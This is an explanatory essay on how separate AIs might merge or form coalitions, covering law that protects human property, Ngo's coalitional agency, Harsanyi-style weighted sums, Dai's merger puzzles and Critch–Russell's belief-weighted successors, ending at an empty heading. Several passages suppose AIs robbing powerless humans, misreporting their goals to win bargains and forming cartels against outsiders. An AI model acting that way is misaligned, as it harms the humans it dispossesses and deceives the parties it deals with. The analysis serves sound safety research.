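This argument is strong against a one-off deal with a single AI. Hanson's retirees are in a somewhat different position because they already own property and are not asking any AI for a favour. Their safety depends on whether the AIs would find it dangerous to let one another steal.

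### Why AIs might protect human property anyway

The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, posted on LessWrong in response to Hanson, gives the best reason to think separate AIs would trade under law. If there were only one AI and one human, the AI should take the human's property whenever it would gain more from the resources than the human does, by more than it would lose through the theft. In a large group, however, law amounts to a commitment by everyone to side with the victim whenever the strong try to rob the weak. This arrangement can last as long as no agent is more powerful than all the others combined, and two of the forces that sustain it don't depend on human kindness.

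Robbing a minority is hard to plot, because an agent that wants to do it must win over a majority before anyone reports the plan, and everyone it approaches has reason to expose it. Robbing one group also sets a precedent that makes it easier to rob the next, and many members of the majority could be in that next group.

Suppose ten equally powerful AIs each own 10 units of resources, and humans own another 10 but have no power. If the AIs divided the humans' property equally, each would gain 1 unit. An AI that thought it had more than a 10% chance of losing everything in a later seizure would do better to leave the humans alone, unless it expected to profit from later seizures itself.

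Human societies offer some evidence on how much of this depends on empathy. The essay considers groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. It reports an impression, not based on extensive research, that societies often treat these groups terribly but usually much better than they would without law.

The precedent is weaker if humans are obviously a special case, because AIs can then rob humans and trust each other to stop there. The colonial powers had a similarly clear line between their victims and everyone else. The essay therefore recommends blurring the line between humans and AIs by having a wide range of AIs and human–machine combinations, and by encouraging trade and friendship between humans and AIs. It warns strongly against giving the two separate legal systems.

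Divergence among AIs could help protect the rule. If the ten AIs differ in many ways, any of them might be in the next minority, so each has a reason to defend it. If nine of them come from one lineage and are still very similar, only the tenth has much to fear. Mergers also reduce the number of independent powers that could punish a theft. If all ten AIs merged, the successor could take the humans' 10 units without worrying about precedent, and what it left them would depend entirely on its goal.

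## The case for a coalition that keeps its members' goals

AIs could also unite in a coalition whose members keep their own goals and follow an agreed procedure. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this coalitional agency. One of his examples is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

Ngo first applied the idea to a single mind. *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that protect themselves and bargain with one another as the agent learns. A crude early goal could keep some influence after the mind becomes much cleverer because it secured that influence early, much as childhood goals still affect an adult. Ngo concedes that this assumes a lot, since training may change a neural network whether or not its goals agree. In a later version of the argument, from March 2025, Ngo also considers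 what separate agents with clear goals would become if they joined together. This part of the argument doesn't depend on whether minds contain smaller agents.

### Two agents who want cake

The standard view, which rests on Harsanyi's theorem, is that merging agents would become one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo tests this on Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake they get as much as the last. The merged agent gives all the cakes to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cakes, and the slightest inducement could make it give them all to Alice.

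The two lineages could toss a coin to decide whose goal the merged agent will serve. But an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a lottery to both of its possible prizes, so the merged agent would see no point in the toss. Ngo adds that the loser would have a strong incentive to break the deal.

One reader replied that this misjudges agents who really do value every cake equally, because such agents are willing to gamble. Suppose two agents have enough flour for 100 cakes, but one of them, equally likely to be either, will turn out to be easier to bake for, so that the same flour would make 120 cakes for that agent. If they split the flour evenly, each gets either 60 cakes or 50, an average of 55. If they merge into one agent that weights them equally, it gives all the flour to whoever is easier to bake for, so each gets either 120 cakes or none, an average of 60. Both should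 prefer to merge, and the gain comes from the merged agent's willingness to shift all the flour in response to a small difference in how many cakes it makes.

Ngo agreed but replied that this works only under ideal conditions. Each side would gain by misstating how hard its cakes are to make. Whoever learned that no cakes were coming would want to back out. An outsider could also exploit the arrangement. For example, a friend of Alice might sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and Bob's resources would then go to feeding Alice.

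The all-or-nothing result also depends on the tastes Ngo chose. If each extra cake were worth less than the last, the merged agent would divide them. With utility equal to the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give 50 each, and weights of 60–40 give about 69 and 31. If Alice's cakes then became 1% cheaper, Bob would lose a quarter of a cake instead of all 50. The drug-research and data-centre AIs from the running example would probably have tastes like these, because a tenth laboratory usually adds less than the first. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips would be like Ngo's original Alice and Bob.

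### A couple choosing a city

Ngo objects more broadly that nothing separately protects each side's interests after a merger. Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to care about fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their old utilities cannot include a value that neither of them started with.

The researcher Scott Garrabrant makes a related argument against the independence axiom. According to this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B must prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C, if the chance of C is the same in both. It is one of four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximising expected utility. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial and says this one does "enormous structural work".

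Garrabrant's example also has an Alice and a Bob, who are married and must choose a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those were the only options they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, since the plan as a whole already favours Bob. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which breaks the axiom.

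Garrabrant's alternative can produce this choice. For two people with an equal say, it amounts to multiplying their expected utilities instead of adding them, so a gain counts for more when it goes to the person who has less. The utilities in the table are invented.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Boston | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| California (utility 4 for Alice, 10 for Bob) if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.4 | 12.8 | 37 |
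| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 9 | 13 | 36 |

The sum is higher for Boston with or without California. The product is also higher for Boston when there is no job in prospect, but when there is one, the product is higher with Atlanta as the fallback.

The usual defence of the axiom is that people who break it can be led into a loss. Once the job has fallen through, someone could offer to switch the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they paid, they would have bought something they could have chosen for free. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends independence using such series of choices, while *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid losses of this kind. Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse the offer because they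 are keeping to a plan they made when California was still possible. This answer works only if Bob keeps his word when he would do better by reopening the question.

One reader tried to defend the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. If moving to Atlanta after missing out on the job is a different outcome from moving there when there was never a job, the couple's choices can maximize the expected value of a single utility function. But that function is no longer a fixed-weight sum of the partners' utilities for the three cities. It also includes a concern for what might have happened, which is roughly the kind of added value Ngo thought a merger should allow.

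Another reader pointed out that Bob could pay Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant assumes they have no efficient way to do this. AIs that own chips and power stations often would have one, so the example is less troubling for them than for a married couple.

### Procedures that reward honesty

The parties don't start out knowing both utility functions. If they did, they could easily write down a weighted sum of the two. Ngo argues that in general they can only learn them by asking each other, and either side might lie.

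In the running example, equal weights select the joint plan, which is worth 82 to each AI. Suppose the drug-research AI claims to value taking everything at 130 instead of its true 100. The average for that outcome rises from 70 to 85, above the joint plan's 82, so a successor built on these reports would give the drug-research AI everything. The data-centre AI would get 40, less than the 44 it expected from a war. Capping reports at 100 would not prevent this, because the drug-research AI could understate the value of every other outcome.

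A procedure is incentive-compatible if no member can gain by misreporting its goals or departing from the rules. Ngo's best-known example is "I cut, you choose". The drug-research AI would divide the laboratories and power stations into two lots, and the data-centre AI would pick one. If the drug-research AI makes the lots equally valuable to itself, it gets half of the value by its own estimate, whichever lot the other picks. Ngo doesn't expect every problem to have such a neat solution.

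Members could also vote, draw lots for each decision, take charge of different kinds of decisions, or let one member choose which of the others decides. Ngo thinks they should bargain over procedures like these rather than outcomes, because nobody can list in advance every situation a powerful agent will face. When something unexpected comes up, a member with a vote can still use it, whereas a list of agreed outcomes may not cover the case.

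Ngo suggests a different procedure for each part of decision-making:

- **Prediction markets for beliefs.** Members buy and sell shares that pay out if an event occurs, so the price serves as the coalition's estimate of its probability. A member that distorts the price loses money to those who correct it.
- **Auctions for plans.** Members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns. A member that exaggerates its plan's value pays too much.
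- **Votes for values.** Markets don't help here, because no later event shows which values were right. Ngo favours random ballots, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

Random ballots give members a reason to compromise. Suppose the drug-research AI holds 60% of the votes and the data-centre AI 40%, and each votes to take everything. The drug-research AI's expected utility is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, and the data-centre AI's is 64. Both would do better by voting for the joint plan, which is worth 82 to each. But if the drug-research AI held more than 70% of the votes, it would do better by voting to take everything, just as a weight above 70% made the weighted sum give it everything. Ngo also notes a weakness of letting members bargain, which is that each has a reason to start from an extreme position to win larger concessions.

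Ngo hypothesizes that agents bargaining over how to decide would often end up with something like this combination. The market's prices would then be the coalition's beliefs, and the results of its votes would be its goals. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative. Incentive compatibility alone also does little to identify the right procedure because, as one reader observed, economists can turn any procedure into an honest one on paper by treating the members' lying strategies as part of it.

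### What remains of the objection

Another reader argued that a coalition gains nothing over a well-chosen merger. Two merging AIs should want to reach the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, since otherwise another merger would be better for both. Each point where the frontier curves is the best outcome for some weighted sum of their utilities. Where the frontier is straight, as in Ngo's cake example, the AIs can toss a trusted coin to decide which of two weighted sums their successor will maximise. They toss the coin before building the successor, so it doesn't matter that the successor would see no point in tossing one.

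Ngo replied by comparing a merger to a marriage. If each partner decides some things alone, their choices will sometimes clash, so the couple falls short of the frontier. They could reach it if one partner made every decision and gave due weight to the other's interests, but few people would accept this, because nothing would keep the partner in charge considerate. Countries accept the inefficiency of democracy for a similar reason. Ngo is concerned with cases where agents can combine only by consulting existing agents, so that any fully consistent arrangement gives one member too much power.

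Dai's secure joint construction is meant to avoid this, because neither side would control the successor or still exist to back out of the deal. Ngo thinks the construction works only if the AIs' programs contain explicit utility functions that someone can add together.

The cake example therefore doesn't show that a weighted sum is a bad goal. AIs would have little reason to prefer a coalition if they knew each other's utilities, could foresee the situations that mattered and could check their successor. If any of these conditions failed, a member might reasonably accept some waste in return for a lasting say in what happens. Trade under law offers similar protection, but a coalition also lets its members act together against an outsider.

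### When every member gains from pooling

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) ask when joining a combined agent makes every member better off. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the idea that an agent predicts the outcomes it is trying to bring about. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because it matches language model training, which rewards high log-probability for the training text.

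The two main ways to combine two distributions are linear and logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to sum to one. Logarithmic pooling is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities and turning the result back into probabilities. A member counts as better off if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

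Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make all members better off, since one member can gain only if another loses. An average of differing distributions is more spread out than the members' own distributions typically are, and by their measure each member loses when probability moves to outcomes it considers unlikely.

With only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails too. If one agent gives the first outcome a probability of 60% and another gives it 90%, pooling with equal weights gives about 79%. Both agents favour that outcome, so the first gains from the rise from 60% and the second loses from the fall from 90%. If the agents favour different outcomes, the pool moves each towards the outcome it likes less, and both lose.

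With a third outcome, both agents can gain, because they can share a first choice while disagreeing about the alternatives. The table gives an example modelled on the construction in the proof. Each agent has a second choice that the other considers almost impossible.

| Distribution | Shared first choice | First agent's second choice | Second agent's second choice | Expected utility for each agent |
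|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
| Second agent alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | −0.33 |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 |

Multiplication gives each agent something close to a veto. The second choices lose nearly all their probability, which goes to the outcome that both agents like best. Two descendants of one model might be in this position if they agreed about most things. But Lee and colleagues show that members that differ only slightly from the pooled agent cannot all gain, so copies that have barely diverged would get little from pooling. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every agent gain. When an agent made of parts joins a pool, the whole can gain while one of its parts loses, so a lineage might benefit from a deal that harms one of its members.

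The theorem gives less support to Ngo's coalition than it may seem to. The method that can benefit everyone is based on a weighted sum of utilities, which Ngo found too inflexible. Linear pooling is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen member decide, much like a random ballot in which nobody compromises. The result therefore suggests that random ballots would need the bargaining Ngo expects to accompany them.

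The gains also depend on what the agents would do alone. In the model, an agent acting alone draws an outcome at random from its distribution, so each agent in the table ends up with its second choice a tenth of the time. An agent that always chose its favourite would score −0.11 alone, which is better than its score in either pool. Real AIs might also merge to avoid a war or share resources, but the model leaves out both reasons.

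### Holding the coalition together

Members that keep their own goals can also keep drifting, and a member may later want to leave. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements that parties can extend or end, recommends that coalitions of software agents divide the long-term gains instead of each period's gains, and end an agreement only if all members consent. The consent rule is hard to enforce on sovereign states, but software agents could put up collateral that they lose by leaving, or have a shared protocol carry out the agreement.

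The model assumes that nobody makes mistakes or has private information and that circumstances never change, so members never come to regret an agreement that is hard to leave. Those assumptions don't hold for a diverging lineage. If the drug-research AI came to care about something new, a strict agreement would hold it to terms chosen for its old goal, while a loose one would give the data-centre AI little to rely on. The study also warns that a coalition can be efficient for its members but a cartel to everyone else. Keeping the members' goals separate would not by itself protect humans outside the coalition.

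Decisions could also become slow and muddled. *Coalitional agency* cites Hanson's work on organisational rot, in which an organisation becomes dysfunctional as its parts lose their clear boundaries. Giving every member a say in every decision makes this more likely. Ngo suggests giving members clear areas of responsibility or reorganising them from time to time, but members might not trust a reorganisation imposed from above. Clear areas of responsibility can also cause problems. In the sepsis experiment, teams of Claude agents did badly partly because each agent kept to its own part of the job.

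Safety researchers may object that a coalition's behaviour is hard to predict. One reader argued that a powerful AI should keep the same goal as it learns new facts, and that bargaining among imperfect members makes this hard to guarantee. A merged agent with a fixed goal would be easier to analyse, but that is reassuring only if the goal is good.

Coalitions would also have to compete with merged agents. Dai worries that if agents with simple, explicit goals can merge easily, others will feel pressure to simplify their own goals before they understand them. Ngo agrees that simple goals make merging easier and gives human parallels. Companies can buy one another fairly easily because most roughly aim at shareholder value, and royal marriages could unite countries because a monarch's interests stood in for those of a whole people. If a small council came to control advanced AI, a dictatorship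 could join by getting its dictator a seat, while a democracy might be divided over giving its current leader so much power.

Ngo still hopes that complicated goals can survive. Few existing agents want their goals simplified, so the rest have a reason to resist the pressure together. But they would have to organise before the agents with simple goals merge, and by Ngo's account agents with simple goals combine more easily.

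## Whether one utility function can satisfy both sides

Dai's kind of merger needs a single utility function that both AIs would accept for their successor. The usual candidate is a weighted sum of their own utility functions. Ngo objects to how such a successor would behave, but the merger could also fail earlier, because in some cases at least one of the AIs would reject every fixed weighted sum. How serious this problem is depends mostly on whether the AIs share the same beliefs.

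### Harsanyi's theorem

The case for a weighted sum rests on Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post that applies the theorem to AI, starts from two axioms. The first is that every member and the AI acting for them satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so they all rank lotteries by expected utility. The second is that if every member prefers A to B, so does the AI.

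The third assumption, shared beliefs, often goes unstated. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch pointed out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes access to the facts, whereas real parties only have beliefs. Under all three assumptions, the AI's utility function must be w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with weights that stay the same whatever it observes.

Critch and Russell give a geometric argument for this. Each policy, a complete plan for how the successor will act, is a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the drug-research AI's expected utility, and the vertical axis shows the data-centre AI's. In the running example, the joint plan is at (82, 82), and the outcomes in which one side takes everything are at (100, 40) and (40, 100).

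The successor can also toss a coin at the start, then follow one policy on heads and another on tails. Each AI's expected utility is the average of what the two policies would give it, so the new point lies halfway between the old ones. With a biased coin, the successor can reach any other point on the line between them. The set of reachable points is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

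Points with the same value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Higher values correspond to parallel lines further up and to the right. Sliding the line outwards until it is about to leave the set maximises the sum, and the last point it touches is the best policy for those weights. Because the set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point also has a straight line through it that touches the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives weights for which the point is best.

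The graph also shows why the switch at 70% in the running example is abrupt. At 70–30, the line lies flat along the edge between (82, 82) and (100, 40). Both ends score 82, since 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, so the successor is indifferent between all points on the edge. Tilting the line any further moves the contact point all the way to (100, 40).

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but the AIs may not be able to specify them before they know their options. Dai raised this objection in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post about a similar result by Stuart Armstrong. Suppose two AIs always choose the option that is best for whichever of them does worse. Offered utilities of (60, 60) or (100, 50), they take (60, 60), which a weighted sum would choose only if the first AI's weight were 20% or less. Offered (60, 60) or (50, 100), they take (60, 60) again, which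 requires a weight of at least 80%. Each choice is Pareto-optimal, but no single pair of weights produces both.

The reply in that discussion was that AIs with shared expectations about the choices ahead should evaluate a single policy covering all of those choices. If the two offers are equally likely, always taking (60, 60) gives each AI an expected utility of 60. Taking (100, 50) from the first offer and (50, 100) from the second gives each of them 75, and a successor with equal weights would make those choices. Departing from fixed weights therefore lowers both AIs' expected utility, as long as they agree on the odds.

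Dai still had a reasonable complaint. If two AIs must agree on a policy before they can work out the weights, they have already made the decision by other means, and the weighted sum only records it.

### Goals that leave no room for compromise

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave two examples in which a simple merger fails. In one, an AI that wants paperclips meets an AI that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, and if they split the universe evenly, both fail. Both might also fail if they fight a destructive war, so they have a reason to look for a deal.

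Suppose a successor devoted to paperclips would have a 51% chance of reaching the 60% mark, and one devoted to staples a 49% chance. If a merged successor maximises the plain sum of the two utilities, paperclips score 0.51 and staples 0.49, so it puts everything into paperclips and the staple AI's chance falls to zero. If the staple AI knows these figures beforehand, it will refuse to merge.

The two policies are at (0.51, 0) and (0, 0.49) on the graph, and the edge of the reachable set is the straight line between them. All the compromises lie on that line, and the successor can reach them only by choosing between the two policies at random. But almost any pair of weights selects one of the two policies rather than a compromise.

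The coin toss that settles Ngo's cake example works here too. The LessWrong writer cousin_it proposed a general version, in which the AIs bargain over a lottery between different weights, draw from it once, and build a successor with the weights drawn.

A related method uses a coin to break a tie. Suppose the paperclip AI's utility has a weight of 0.49 and its preferred policy has a 51% chance of success, while the staple AI's utility has a weight of 0.51 and its preferred policy has a 49% chance. The two policies score the same, because 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.51 × 0.49, so a fair coin can decide between them. This gives the paperclip AI a 25.5% chance of success overall and the staple AI a 24.5% chance. If a war would have given each of them a 15% chance, both should agree to the merger.

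But exact indifference is fragile. A successor that later raised its estimate for paperclips from 51% to 52% would have a reason to abandon staples even if staples had won the toss. Tossing a coin between weights of 60–40 and 40–60 is more robust. Paperclips score 0.306 and staples 0.196 under the first weighting, compared with 0.204 and 0.294 under the second. Each AI still has the same chance of winning the toss, and small changes in the estimates no longer affect which goal the successor pursues.

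If one side were stronger, the AIs could use a biased draw. Either way, they should hand over their resources to something they both trust before drawing, so that the loser cannot back out.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, builds the coin flip into the successor, which stores some random numbers at the start and uses them to choose one policy permanently. Critch also considers changing the utility functions very slightly so that the straight edge becomes a curve. A weighted sum could then pick out a point in the middle, and the parties would lose very little, but Critch leaves the details to later work.

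Dai concluded from examples like this that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. On this view, standard decision theory was made for individuals and may not suit an agent that represents a group. The lottery over weights weakens that conclusion for the paperclip case, because whichever successor the AIs build is an ordinary maximiser. But a commenter on *A fungibility theorem* observed that someone who values fairness may care about the whole lottery, and that a utility function defined only on final outcomes cannot represent that preference.

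Two descendants of one model are less likely to face this problem, because they probably still share many goals. The drug-research and data-centre AIs have a joint plan that is good for both, and any weights between 30–70 and 70–30 select it. They would need a lottery only if they had drifted so far apart that no such plan existed.

### Two guesses at a combination

In Dai's other example, the two AIs want the same thing but have different beliefs. They find an alien safe with a combination lock. The next day they can try to open it, at a cost of $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that its guess at the combination is right, but their guesses differ because they have different priors (the probabilities an agent starts from before it sees any evidence).

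If the AIs stay separate, each expects its guess to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2, so both try. If they merge beforehand and the successor averages their beliefs, it gives each AI's guess a probability of about 0.45. A guess is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the successor keeps the money. (Even if each AI put its remaining 10% on the other's guess, a guess would be worth only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.) Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

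They could instead give one AI's beliefs more weight. If the mix is 80–20 in favor of the first AI, its guess has a probability of about 0.72 and is worth 2.16, so the successor would try it. But the second AI would see this as wasting a dollar.

An outsider might well agree with the cautious successor, since the two combinations cannot both be 90% likely and at least one AI must be badly overconfident. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), by the economists Pivato and Tchouante, describes Philippe Mongin's earlier work on this kind of problem. Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down when beliefs differ. He later traced the failure to what he called spurious unanimity, where people all favour the same choice for reasons that cannot all be correct. Here both AIs favour spending money on the safe, but each thinks that only its own guess is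 worth paying for.

However, that does not make either AI more willing to sign, because each thinks the other is the overconfident one and expects to lose from a merger that overrides its own judgement.

### The cake bet

Critch and Russell looked for terms that parties with different beliefs would accept. In their main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they have not seen yet. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes but is not persuaded by it.

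If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. By their own estimates, both are better off betting on the colour.

No fixed pair of weights produces this bet. The cake's colour doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys eating it, so once the robot has seen the cake, the weighted sum ranks the three possible divisions the same way for either colour. The table shows what a robot with fixed weights would do.

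| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits the cake or gives it all to Bob | 20 at most | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits the cake or gives it all to Alice | 20 to 30 | 20 at most |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
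| Not fixed, depends on colour | Gives it to whoever predicted the colour | 27 | 27 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two divisions, so it could use the colour to break the tie, but one owner would still expect no more than 20.

The lottery that fixed the paperclip case does not help here either. If a fair coin decided who got the whole cake, Alice and Bob would each expect only 15, which is worse than splitting it. A bet on the colour is more attractive than a coin toss because each of them thinks the odds are in their own favour.

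### How the weights move

Critch and Russell derive a general rule for what a successor must do if it is to be Pareto-optimal by the parties' own estimates. When it considers an action, it judges how good the action is for each party using that party's beliefs. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party's original beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed so far. It then chooses the action that maximises

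w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ is the first party's initial weight, P₁ is the probability it gave to the observations (taking the successor's past actions as given), and E₁[U₁] is that party's expected utility from the action, updated on what the successor has seen.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the whole cake to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If each had been only 60% sure of the color, the weights would have become 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the whole cake would then score 18, and the robot would split it.

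The proof reuses the geometric argument from the graph, which still works when beliefs differ, provided that each axis measures a party's expected utility by that party's own beliefs. So every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of these expected utilities, as judged before anyone has seen the cake. Alice and Bob's bet is the best policy for starting weights of 50–50.

Suppose a single agent does not know which of two worlds it is in. In one, Alice's beliefs describe how things work and only her utility counts, and in the other the same is true of Bob. If the agent gives these worlds probabilities equal to the starting weights, its expected utility from any policy is the weighted sum, so its best policy is also Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob. As the agent sees more, it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, to revise the probability that it is in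 Alice's world. That revised probability is Alice's new weight. Critch remarks that a change of weights might feel to such an agent like finding the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

If the parties have the same beliefs, they always assign the same probability to the observations. Their relative weights then never change, and Harsanyi's theorem follows as a special case.

A successor of this kind could also open Dai's safe by trying both combinations, then use the contents for whichever AI had guessed correctly. Each AI would then expect 2.7 from its guess, the same as it would expect alone.

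### The side that predicts badly

Over a long period, a small difference in forecasting can cause one side to lose almost all its influence. Suppose the drug-research AI and the data-centre AI merge with equal weights, and their successor observes a series of similar events. The drug-research AI had given each event a 60% chance, and the data-centre AI had given it 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio of the drug-research AI's weight to the data-centre AI's by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and each one that doesn't happen multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The table shows the weights if the 60% forecast is accurate.

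| Chances for the event to happen | Times it happened | Drug-research AI's weight | Data-centre AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 30 | 73% | 27% |
| 100 | 60 | 88% | 12% |
| 200 | 120 | 98% | 2% |

After 50 observations, the drug-research AI's weight is already above 70%. If the successor then had to decide how to use the laboratories and power stations, it would give the drug-research AI everything, which is worse for the data-centre AI than a war. The data-centre AI still had a reason to sign, because it expected the event to happen about half the time. If the event had happened 25 times out of 50, the data-centre AI's weight would have been about 74%, and it would have received everything.

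A side takes an even greater risk if it gives an event a probability of zero. If the event then happens, that side's weight falls to zero, and no later accurate forecast can restore it.

Critch does not recommend building successors this way. In the interview with Filan, Critch called the theorem partly a negative result, because a system that follows it settles a small bet between its owners at every step, forever. People might agree to the deal because it looks excellent by their own estimates, and some of those estimates would be badly wrong. But Critch also saw a drawback to ruling out such bets, because they make cooperation more attractive in advance. Parties that find a joint system unattractive may build rival systems and end up fighting.

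Some economists think that bets like these should not count as improvements. Two people who trade because their tastes differ can both be right about what they want, but if they trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them is mistaken. These economists would count a deal as an improvement only if everyone would still prefer it under some single set of beliefs. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would prefer it to an even split only if the chance of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if that chance were below 1/3.

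A designer who wanted a fair successor might adopt this test, and would then have less reason to let the weights change. The test is less useful for predicting what two AIs would do on their own, because both would still prefer the bet and the test gives them no reason to turn it down.

The losing side may also want to reopen the deal. Once Bob sees a red cake, he knows that he will get nothing and that an even split would give him 20. Critch and Russell suggest that contracts with built-in bets might be easier to negotiate, but only if the parties stay willing to honour them after the bets are settled. Reneging is a greater danger in a coalition than after a complete merger, because the loser still exists and may control its own resources.

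AIs could avoid much of the problem by sharing what they know before they merge. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational agents with the same prior cannot keep disagreeing once each knows the other's beliefs, knows that the other knows, and so on. Critch told Filan that these conditions are very unrealistic for people, whose genes, cultures and educations differ.

Copies of one AI may come closer to meeting these conditions. They start with the same neural network, so in a sense they share a prior, and many of their later disagreements could come from having seen different data. If they pooled that data, their forecasts might largely converge, and giving each side's goals a fixed weight would then be nearly good enough. But fine-tuning can also change how a model draws conclusions from the same evidence, and pooling data would not undo that.

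An AI may also be reluctant to give away what it knows. Critch suggests that a better-informed party could sell its information in return for more weight. Parties might also misreport their beliefs to get better terms, and the theorem doesn't prevent this. The theorem covers only what agents learn from observation, but two AIs that had seen the same evidence could still disagree about the result of a long calculation that neither had finished. Critch considers it a major shortcoming that the framework doesn't deal with beliefs that change through thinking alone.

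### Whether updateless agents escape the problem

According to cousin_it, updateless agents would avoid the problem with differing beliefs. An ordinary agent revises its probabilities when it learns something, then does whatever now looks best. An updateless agent chooses a plan at the start that covers everything it might observe, and keeps to it because it still judges its actions from its original point of view. Dai proposed updateless decision theory, a theory of such agents.

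For an updateless agent, a belief works much like a strength of preference. An agent that is 90% sure the cake will be red makes the same plans as one that thinks both colours are equally likely but cares nine times as much about what happens if it is red. Alice's beliefs can therefore be built into her utility function. Her utility for a plan is 0.9 times the value of her share if the cake is red plus 0.1 times the value of her share if it is green. Bob's is the same with the colours reversed.

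A plain sum of these new utility functions selects the bet. Giving the cake to whoever predicted its colour scores 27 + 27 = 54, while always splitting it scores 40 and always giving all of it to the same person scores 30. The weights can stay fixed because each person's utility function already puts more emphasis on the colour they expect. A merger between updateless agents can therefore use a fixed weighted sum even if their beliefs differ.

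This restores the mathematics, but the result is no better for whoever predicts badly, since Bob still gets nothing if the cake is red. His attitude may change, though, because an updateless Bob judges the deal as he did before he saw the cake, when it was worth 27 to him. If Alice could tell in advance whether he would keep his word, she would have refused the deal had he planned to back out after losing, so he has a reason to honour it.

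Updateless agents still have to agree on a deal. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post, argues that updateless agents with different priors may choose very different policies and fail to coordinate. Each has to decide how much its plan should depend on what the others do, and no rule for making that decision works for every set of beliefs.

*Geometric UDT*, a more recent post, changes how an updateless agent combines its hypotheses. The agent treats them roughly like parties to a negotiation. Each hypothesis has a fallback, which is what the agent would achieve under that hypothesis if it updated in the ordinary way. The agent chooses the policy with the highest product of gains over these fallbacks, so a large gain under one hypothesis cannot make up for no gain under another. A merged AI that treated its two predecessors' outlooks like this would have a reason to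 leave both better off than their fallbacks, but it would no longer be maximising a fixed weighted sum.

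## Whether trained neural networks have goals that can be combined

Adding two utility functions together is easy once someone has written them down, but nobody writes one down for a language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output improves, and any goals the model acquires are encoded somewhere in those numbers. The weights in a deal between AIs are unrelated, so "shares" is a safer word for them.

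### Dai's replies to the objection

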